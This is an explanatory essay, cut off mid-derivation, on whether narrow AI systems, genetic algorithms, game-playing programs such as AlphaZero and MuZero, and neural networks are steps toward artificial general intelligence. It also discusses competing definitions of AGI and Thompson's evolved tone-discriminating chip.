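# Narrow AI, Black-Box Methods and Neural Networks as Steps Toward Artificial General Intelligence

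## What do "narrow", "general" and "black box" mean here?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and some think such a machine already exists. They also disagree about how AGI would arise. One long-standing view is that it will develop from methods engineers already use, and the debate is mostly about four of them.

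Narrow AI systems each do one task well, and supporters of this approach hope that enough of them, combined or broadened, would cover everything people do. Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection by scoring a population of candidate designs, keeping the better ones, and mixing and altering them. Because evolution produced human minds, supporters think imitating it might produce artificial ones. Software that writes software could in principle write successively better versions of itself. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Their supporters expect a large enough network to learn whatever a brain can.

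The documentary filmmaker James Barrat brought all four to a wide audience across several chapters of *Our Final Invention* (2013), which warns that AI could drive humanity to extinction. The opening chapter mentions the AI in phones and cars, question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson, and "cognitive architectures", whose makers hope to reach human-level intelligence. A later chapter, which The Daily Beast printed as *This Is What Happens When You Teach Machines*, covers genetic programming, the kind of genetic algorithm that evolves computer code. Barrat calls it "software that writes software" and thinks the builders of AGI will almost certainly use tools of this sort. Neural networks appear in a chapter on the statistician I. J. Good, reprinted as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, where Barrat expects them to "play a big role in AGI systems".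 These claims are fairly modest, because a tool can play a big role in a machine without being what makes it general.

### Narrow systems and the name for their opposite

A narrow AI system performs well on one task or family of tasks and cannot carry its skill elsewhere. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could play only chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its amino acids. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judge in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that it does this better than the world's top scientists. However, it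 cannot apply that skill to chess, or to anything else far from proteins. A narrow system can still be superhuman at its task, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel that was published in 2007. The term caught on because of discontent with projects like Deep Blue. In *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of the field's original goal, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a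 pejorative that divided researchers into those doing the real work and those wasting their time on games. She adds that many of the "narrow" projects later helped the field advance.

### Four definitions and one machine

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released Astra, a language model. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text and then usually gets further training in following instructions and solving problems. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived with Astra or be imminent. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how AGI is defined.

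OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Whether Astra meets this definition is open to dispute. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing Goertzel could not do alone, only faster. Speed should count under this definition, since a worker who finishes the same job in a tenth of the time outperforms the slower one, but a single researcher's experience is thin evidence about "most" work. It is also unclear which work OpenAI means. If cooking and bricklaying count, a language model without a body fails at a large part of it. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that a company may hold back a capable system for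 legal or ethical reasons, so that its economic value never shows.

Google DeepMind's levels give a firmer but less impressive answer. Morris and colleagues class systems as narrow or general and grade the performance of each from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "Superhuman". They rate Deep Blue as Exceptional Narrow AI, AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI, and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Emerging AGI. Astra is a much stronger system of the same kind as ChatGPT, so it must be at least Emerging AGI. It is hard to say how much higher it ranks, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count as general or what share of them a system must master. They say that "Competent AGI" best matches most older ideas of AGI and that OpenAI's threshold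 is closer to "Exceptional", so a system can be an AGI on DeepMind's scale but fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

The two also differ over autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that OpenAI includes it in the definition, whereas the DeepMind levels grade it on a separate scale. A very capable model that acts only when a person calls on it could meet DeepMind's criteria but not OpenAI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who argue that a table with two columns hides the degrees of breadth and propose five degrees instead. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since suggested testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system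 that scored below the human median on any of the ten would count as having a significant weakness.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent under test. An environment μ is any task or world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, according to probabilities that a computer can calculate. E is the infinite set of all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Because E is infinite, its environments cannot all have equal weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

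The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, it favours continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits those four numbers just as well and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The disagreement matters because changing the weights can change which of two agents ranks higher.

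Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its V is high for chess, but chess has a small weight, and its V is low in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. Astra would surely score far above Deep Blue, but nobody can say by how much, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Υ also ranks agents without setting a score at which general intelligence begins.

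François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what was built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks lie from that experience. Skill is only the result of this process. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, argues that developers with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill, which hides how well it generalises to cases unlike those it met in training. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of a human, and it calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

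By this standard, Astra looks like a failure. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire Internet; it would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. A defender of language models might reply that the training text stands in for evolution and schooling, and that only the model's performance on new tasks afterwards should count. Chollet's definition leaves little room for that reply, because it discounts priors as well as experience. But Chollet does not offer it as the only correct definition, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes the seemingly fair criticism that efficient learning is clearly a manifestation of intelligence, but the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it. Someone worried about jobs has little reason to care how much text the machine needed, but it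 matters a great deal when asking whether a method leads to generality, because a system that has practised a million tasks may look the same as one that can pick up any task until both are given an unfamiliar one.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds nearly the opposite view from Chollet. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that the first large language models were already general, if not very good, and so were already AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question. Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, any single score is suspect, but the objection would not apply to a profile of separate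 faculties like the one Burnell and colleagues propose.

### Two senses of "black box"

Barrat defines a black box as a tool whose input and output people understand but whose procedure in between is obscure. One example in *Our Final Invention* is an electronic circuit, evolved by computer scientist John Koza's genetic programs, that converts voltage to current more accurately than a human-designed circuit. Nobody could explain why it worked better, and some of its parts looked superfluous. Barrat has more recently applied the term to generative AI, in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*. In this sense, "black box" describes what people currently know about a system, so a system can become less of a black box as they study it.

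Engineers also use "black box" to describe a kind of search. A black-box search tries candidates and uses only the score each one receives, with no information about why a candidate did well or badly or which change would help. Genetic algorithms work this way. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* compares them to a standard amplifier circuit to which the engineer only has to add a feedback element suited to the problem. In a genetic algorithm, that element is the evaluator, the program or measurement that scores each candidate.

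A method can be a black box in one sense and not the other. Suppose a genetic algorithm varies the thickness of the struts in a steel bracket and receives only the load at which each version broke. The search is black-box, but any engineer may be able to measure and analyse the winning bracket. The reverse is true of language models. Their usual training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each connection in the network would reduce the error, so the search uses far more information than a score, but nobody can fully explain the finished network. Barrat writes that "Like genetic algorithms, ANNs are 'black box' systems" (ANNs are artificial neural networks). This is a reasonable description of what the two methods produce, but it is wrong about how most modern networks are trained, and the way a method searches has a lot to do with how much it can achieve.

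### What would count as a step

Barrat concedes that genetic programming is not self-aware or self-improving, but calls it "another step in that direction". The word "step" can express at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

Sometimes it means that the method will supply a part of a general system. Barrat's remarks about genetic programming and neural networks are mostly of this kind. Supporting such a claim would require a general system that contains the part and gets noticeably worse without it. The part's presence alone would not be enough, since every AI system also contains a power supply. This evidence is hard to collect even in principle. *AI-GAs* (2019) discusses a plan to assemble general intelligence from separate machine-learning modules, perhaps dozens or hundreds of them, and notes that the successful attempts so far had combined about six to thirteen.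 Such projects were rare, and their researchers could not assess what each module contributed.

A much stronger claim is that the method itself becomes general when people scale it up. Many people regard language models this way, and the IEEE overview *Artificial general intelligence* describes the view that generality may emerge from sufficient data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and computing power. Evidence for this claim has to show breadth, because performance can improve without it. Between Deep Blue and Stockfish, a leading chess program of 2023, chess computers moved up a row in the DeepMind table, from Exceptional to Superhuman, but stayed in the narrow column. Scaling would have to produce competence at tasks outside the training, without engineers adding a new method for each. Chollet's worry about skill gained from extra training data applies fully here,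 because developers who enlarge a system usually enlarge its training data as well.

The last claim is only that general intelligence in a machine is possible. Barrat relies for this on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a simple idealised computer can carry out any procedure that can be written as step-by-step instructions. If the brain's processes are such a procedure, a computer could run them too. The argument depends on that condition, and evidence for it would have to concern brains and computation. Success in building a particular product bears on it only indirectly. Even a complete proof would not show which method will produce general intelligence, or whether it will take ten years or a thousand.

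## Do advances in narrow systems add up to general intelligence?

Talk of steps toward general intelligence is much older than Barrat's book, and it tends to follow whichever machine has most recently impressed people. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got a similar welcome. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects these remarks as examples of a fallacy. The reasoning behind them goes roughly like this:

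1. All intelligent abilities lie on one scale, with chess programs near the bottom and human minds much higher up.
2. Each success on a narrow task moves the field up the scale.
3. Nothing between here and the human level will stop researchers from climbing further.

If all three premises are true, every narrow success brings general intelligence closer, and enough of them will reach it.

The early AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman came close to stating the whole argument in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. They placed the programs of the day at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence" and wrote that nobody had produced any evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle further along. Paul Armer, who had suggested the continuum, more cautiously allowed that machines might have an upper limit but saw no evidence that existing machines were close to it. The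 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes both passages in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and answers with a parody in which a fifteenth-century enthusiast defends the search for the philosopher's stone in almost the same words. The parody is fair, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that it is on the way.

### The first-step fallacy

Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward flying to the moon. His brother Stuart, an engineer, later replaced the man with a monkey, and Mitchell quotes that version. The term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

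Bar-Hillel had seen the pattern in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in their first year, and many of them came to believe that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. By Dreyfus's count, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years and mainly learned how complicated language is.

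This story is a problem for the third premise but not necessarily for the first. Translation could lie on a smooth scale where progress gets harder, in which case early speed is a bad guide to when the goal will be reached. Dreyfus considered that possibility, comparing it to acceleration toward the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last, but he preferred a more drastic explanation, that there is no single scale. His evidence included transcripts of chess players thinking aloud. The players first "zeroed in" on a promising part of the board, without examining the pieces one by one, and only then began "counting out" moves and replies, whereas computers could only count out. Dreyfus thought everyday language and perception depended on context in a similar way, so he classed natural-language translation as totally intractable for digital computers and expected only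 limited success in chess.

Later results have undermined those boundaries. Deep Blue won at chess mostly by counting out possible moves, and by 2021 even Mitchell listed chess, Go and translation among hundreds of languages as things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. These successes don't make first-step reasoning valid, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Moreover, researchers improved translation by switching to neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, rather than by extending the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s. That looks rather like abandoning one approach and starting on another, as Dreyfus recommended. However, the networks run on digital computers, which he had thought were the wrong kind of machine.

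*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells the story with Mount Everest in place of the tree, then describes the opposite mistake. People can waste time working directly on a problem when work on related problems would have revealed its key components. Climbing trees teaches nobody about rockets, but building a chess program might teach people something about planning, so the monkey analogy cannot settle whether work on narrow AI helps with general intelligence.

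### Mitchell's version and Ngo's reply

Mitchell thinks the obstacle on the supposed continuum is common sense, by which she means the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people that infants have, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. Her evidence bears mostly on the second premise. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Networks can therefore improve until they beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" without becoming much better at comprehending what they read.

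The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Eevee🔹's forum post about the paper (2021), agreed with much of it but thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. His reason was few-shot learning, which Deep Blue could not do. A user could give GPT-3 a few examples of a task, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, and the model would often supply the translation without being retrained.

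This is a good reply, because learning a task from a few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. A sceptic could answer that the examples only select a skill the model had already learned from its training text. That is surely right for French vocabulary, but it is less convincing for a task that somebody has just invented. However, the reply applies only to GPT-3 and gives no reason to think that Deep Blue was a step toward general intelligence. Ngo also grants that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little.

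Ngo also suggested that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected that a game with a finite board and a finite number of pieces is a poor guide to subjects without such limits. Ngo's suggestion has held up well, at least for mathematics.

*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, also on LessWrong, proposes numbers for the continuum. If human-like general intelligence is 100% and chess is 0.001%, the reviewer would put GPT-3 at about 1%, which is closer to the top than to chess in orders of magnitude. The reviewer more or less admits that these figures are guesses, but the choice of scale matters more than the figures. On a linear scale, GPT-3 and the chess program would both be near the bottom. Legg and Hutter's formula would settle the matter in principle, but nobody can compute it, so the first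 premise relies on a scale that nobody can use to measure these systems.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

The same review makes the more useful point that once programmers had mastered chess, they could fairly easily apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of possible moves. Researchers at DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, did something like this over four years. Their sequence of programs is probably the best available test of whether narrow successes build on each other.

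Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the chess computer Deep Blue, credit its victory to a special chess chip, a large parallel computer, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, among other things. The evaluation function scored each position using features that people had chosen, which in programs of this type include piece values, king safety and pawn structure. The machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second and picked the move that led to the best score. Shadbolt (2022) notes in *From So Simple a Beginning* that transferring all this insight and effort to another task proved much harder than winning. Most of the knowledge in the machine was about chess, so its builders would have had to start again for a different game.

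**AlphaGo** had no handwritten evaluation function. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked well. DeepMind instead trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, first on the moves of human experts and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Faster hardware also contributed to this success. By Shadbolt's figures, the hardware that beat Lee was about a million times as powerful as Deep Blue.

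*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes **AlphaGo Zero**, a program that learned without human games. It was given only the rules and began with random play. Its network proposed moves and predicted the winner, and a tree search used those guesses to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choices and the actual results, which made the next round of searching stronger. The program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its designers still gave it some help. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, so they turned every position into eight training examples.

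**AlphaZero** gave up that trick, which fails in chess, where pawns move only forward. It also allowed for draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one design to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same settings, apart from the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

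l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The formula contains nothing specific to chess. Here z is the result of a finished game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win) and v is the result the network predicted. The vector π holds the probabilities that the search gave to each move, and p holds the probabilities that the network gave. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The last term discourages very large weights, with a strength c that the designers choose.

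AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion program Elmo in less than two, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. Silver and colleagues call this approach arguably more "human-like". It resembles the zeroing in that Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do, although the network may not do it the way a person does.

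**MuZero**, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), looked ahead without using the rules. Previous programs had used a perfect simulator to find the position after each move. MuZero replaced the simulator with a learned model in three parts. The first converts the board or screen into an internal state, a list of numbers. The second takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third estimates, from any state, which actions are good and how good the outcome will be. The internal state is trained only to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and outcomes, so it does not have to look like a board.

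MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, whose screens are far more complex than a chessboard, and beat the previous best method on 42 of them. Its median score across the Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of human testers.

Over these five programs, DeepMind removed a great deal of human knowledge and widened the range of tasks, which gives the continuum argument some real support. But Silver and colleagues still trained a separate network for each game, as did the MuZero team, so a network that had mastered chess could not play even beginner-level shogi. Every game also supplied an exact, indisputable score, and practice was nearly unlimited. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. A version limited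 to 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, had a lower median score of 731%. Schrittwieser and colleagues add that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

The trained skills did not accumulate either. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it used nothing AlphaGo had learned from human experts, and AlphaZero started from random weights again for each game. DeepMind's researchers kept the method. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), applies it outside games, to decide how to allocate a limited number of bits in a video. That is a practical problem, but it suits the method for the same reasons games do, because software can measure the size and quality of the compressed video automatically and repeat the exercise as often as necessary. The lineage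 shows that a method can spread widely among tasks of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that have no reliable score or that a person can attempt only once.

### Joining narrow systems together

A large enough collection of narrow programs might do everything a person can, even if no single program becomes general. A person's mind may itself be a collection of specialized parts.

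Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, developed the first half of this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes the mind as many small processes, which he calls agents, none of them intelligent alone. For example, a child's ability to build a tower of blocks might belong to an agent called Builder, which activates other agents to choose a place, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks activates others to find a block, grasp it and put it down. Builder does almost nothing except switch on other agents at the right time, and the skill lies in how the agents are connected.

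Minsky's theory supports the hope of building a mind from simple parts, but it does not imply that accumulating parts is enough. Minsky credits his colleague Seymour Papert with the principle that some of the most important steps in a child's mental growth come from new ways of managing what the child already knows, not just from new skills. If this is right, reorganising existing narrow systems may help more than adding another to a large collection. The theory also remains largely untested, as the few modular projects that *AI-GAs* discusses were small.

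Watson is a more practical test. It combined search, rules, language processing, learning from examples and methods for estimating its own confidence, and in 2011 it beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on questions about almost anything. Together, its narrow parts produced breadth, at least in subject matter. IBM then tried to turn Watson into a physician. Shadbolt reports that transfer again proved very difficult, because a doctor's work is full of changes of task and context, and that IBM ended up with a set of assistants for routine jobs. The engineers had arranged Watson's parts to answer quiz questions, and the system did not adapt that arrangement to medicine on its own.

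Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offers a way around this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a growing range of services, each with a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. The range becomes comprehensive because one of the services is developing new services. When somebody brings a task that no existing system can do, the development services gather data, train a model, then test and deploy it. Drexler bases this model on how AI research already works. A company's research staff, with their tools, can take on almost any task, while each of their products may be narrow. If software gradually took over the research, people could have general capability without building a single agent that does everything.

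The proposal relies on a sensible distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent because of how the child learns, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. A service can have the expert's competence and leave the learning to the development process. But the difficulty then falls on the development services, which would have to work out what an unfamiliar task involves, what would count as doing it well and which data are relevant. If they could do this quickly and with few resources, the system as a whole would be intelligent by Chollet's definition, whether or not its parts were. Drexler would probably agree, since the report's subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. So the model describes a form that general intelligence could take, but gives little reason to think that today's narrow systems will add up to it. It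 may also be slow. A plumber who finds an odd fitting behind a wall can improvise on the spot, whereas a service that does not fit the job would have to be replaced by a newly developed one.

When a task is new, it matters a great deal who or what combines the narrow systems. Engineers can do it in advance for tasks they foresee, as IBM's did for *Jeopardy!*. A human user can choose among the services and check the results, but then the user supplies the general intelligence. A learned system could also do it if it can make sense of an unfamiliar request and decide which tools to use, but such a system would already be the general part. Many AI products in 2026 work this way. A language model, which is a single network trained on many kinds of task, reads the request and calls a search engine, a calculator or some other program. The product could still take on new tasks without the calculator,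 though it would be worse at arithmetic, but it could not do so without the language model.

At DeepMind, human researchers saw that a method for Go might suit shogi or video compression, chose what to use as the score, and trained a new network each time. Only the methods carried over to new tasks, not the trained skills. A collection of trained skills, however large, would therefore lack the ability to adapt methods to new tasks that this research depended on. Drexler's services could supply that ability only if software learned to do the researchers' part of the work.

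## How do genetic algorithms work, and how far have they got?

Genetic algorithms seem to need less human help than DeepMind's game programs did, because the engineer supplies little more than an evaluator and a way to represent candidate solutions. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the method in the 1960s and described it in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975).

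In the simplest version, each candidate is a string of bits. The evaluator scores every string in the population. Selection then draws parents at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen. Crossover cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps the ends, and mutation flips a few bits. The children replace the old population, which completes one generation.

Suppose the score is the number of ones in a string of eight bits, and the first population is A = 11100100 (4 points), B = 01001111 (5), C = 00100010 (2) and D = 10011000 (3). The average is 3.5. If the odds are proportional to the scores, each draw picks B with probability 5/14 and C with probability 2/14. Say four draws produce A, B, B and D. A pairs with B, and the second copy of B pairs with D. Each bit of the children then has a 1 in 16 chance of flipping, so about two of the 32 bits will change.

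| Parents | Cut | Child | Score | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | after bit 2 | 11001111 | 6 | 11101111 | 7 |
| A and B | after bit 2 | 01100100 | 3 | 01100100 | 3 |
| B and D | after bit 5 | 01001000 | 2 | 00001000 | 1 |
| B and D | after bit 5 | 10011111 | 6 | 10011111 | 6 |

Selection raised the average to 4.25 by dropping C and using B twice. Crossover only rearranged the existing 1s, so it didn't change the average, but it put six of them into a single string. One mutation raised a string's score and the other lowered one. If the strings with 7 and 6 points now pair up and the cut falls after the third bit, one of their children will be 11111111. However, only the string with 6 points has a 1 in the fourth position. If it leaves no offspring, crossover can't produce a perfect string unless a mutation first restores that 1.

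It is uncertain whether crossover is the main source of a genetic algorithm's power. Holland thought it was, because it could combine good short pieces from different parents. But in the early 1990s, he, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a test problem to suit crossover, and a simple hill climber solved it much faster than the genetic algorithm. The hill climber flips one bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls.

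### Evolving programs

John Koza, whose evolved circuit Barrat describes, stored each computer program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the tips. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. This avoids the nonsense that would nearly always result from cutting two programs at a random character and swapping the ends. If the parents are the formulas x × x + 1 and (x − 2) × 3, swapping the 1 for the (x − 2) produces x × x + (x − 2) and 1 × 3. The second child is probably useless, but both are valid formulas that an evaluator can score. Mutation replaces a branch with a random one. In more recent systems, a language model often makes the changes instead.

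Koza called this genetic programming, and by 2003 he and his colleagues had counted 36 results they considered competitive with human work. In 21 of these, the evolved design duplicated or infringed a patented invention, and two more were new enough to patent. Matching a patent is a fairly demanding test, because an examiner had judged the idea non-obvious. But Koza's team knew what each invention had to do and could write an evaluator for it, which is often a large part of inventing something. Each run also started from random programs and produced one design, so only the method carried over to the next problem, as with AlphaZero.

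### Thompson's chip

The best-known product of a genetic algorithm is probably a circuit that could tell two musical tones apart. Thompson (1996) describes it in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He evolved the circuit in a corner of 10 × 10 cells on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

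The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or components outside the chip. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, while the waves the circuit had to time were about 100,000 times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson's algorithm was close to the textbook version. It kept 50 strings and copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, using crossover 70% of the time and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. To score a string, the equipment loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference in average output voltage between the two tones.

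In earlier experiments, Thompson's evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, apparently because small improvements earned no credit. He also had to adjust the new evaluator's formula so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero, because the population otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

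The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked right on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about 4,100. He stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The run made roughly a quarter of a million evaluations in a search space of about 10^542 possible strings.

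To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held as many as he could at a constant value without changing its behaviour. He counted only 32 cells in the working part. Some cells were necessary even though they had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged performance, although none of its neighbours used the value it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. No engineer would have designed the circuit this way, because it would mean solving equations for every interaction between the chip's materials. The genetic algorithm could use those interactions because it tested each circuit on the physical chip.

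The same freedom made the circuit dependent on the conditions in which it evolved. During the run, the chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the high tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

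Moving the circuit did less damage than retellings tend to suggest. On a different corner of the same chip, the best string lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson hoped to get sturdier circuits by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. This is sensible, but the engineer has to anticipate which conditions will vary, and even the sturdiest circuit would only distinguish two tones.

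### Evolving neural networks

The candidates can also be neural networks, an approach called neuroevolution. Crossover is difficult here because two networks may do the same thing with their units in a different order, and mixing them can duplicate some functions and lose others. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published a method called NEAT, which numbers each new connection when it first appears so that crossover can match connections with the same number. NEAT starts with very small networks and lets mutations add units and connections. It also groups similar networks into species and makes them compete mainly within their own species, which gives a new structure time to improve before it has to beat the established ones. NEAT did well on small control problems, such as balancing two poles on a moving cart.

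Evolution strategies are close relatives of genetic algorithms that suit much larger networks. Engineers in Berlin developed them in the 1960s, at first with a single parent and a single child, keeping whichever was better. The modern version keeps one network, tries many random changes to its weights, and combines all of them into one step:

θ_new = θ + (α/m) × Σ Z_i ε_i, with Z_i = (R_i − R̄)/s

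Here θ is the list of the network's n weights and m is the number of trials. For each trial i, the program draws a list ε_i of n random numbers from a bell curve, adds a small multiple of it to the weights, and records the altered network's reward R_i. R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m rewards, so Z_i is positive for above-average trials and negative for below-average ones. The update moves the weights towards changes that did well and away from changes that did badly, and α sets the size of the step. The method doesn't use crossover or keep any of the trial networks.

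Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in this approach with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In simulated control tasks and video games, their method performed about as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, usually by gradient descent.

### Why a billion weights should be too many

The direction in which the reward rises fastest is called the gradient. Each random change to the weights has n components, and only one of them lies along the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out what this does to the combined step in the simplest case, where the reward is a straight slope. The step moves an expected distance α along the gradient. It also moves about α√((n − 1)/m) in directions at right angles to it, which do nothing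 for the reward. More trials shrink this useless part, but only in proportion to their square root. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is therefore about

1/√(1 + (n − 1)/m) ≈ √(m/n), when n is much larger than m.

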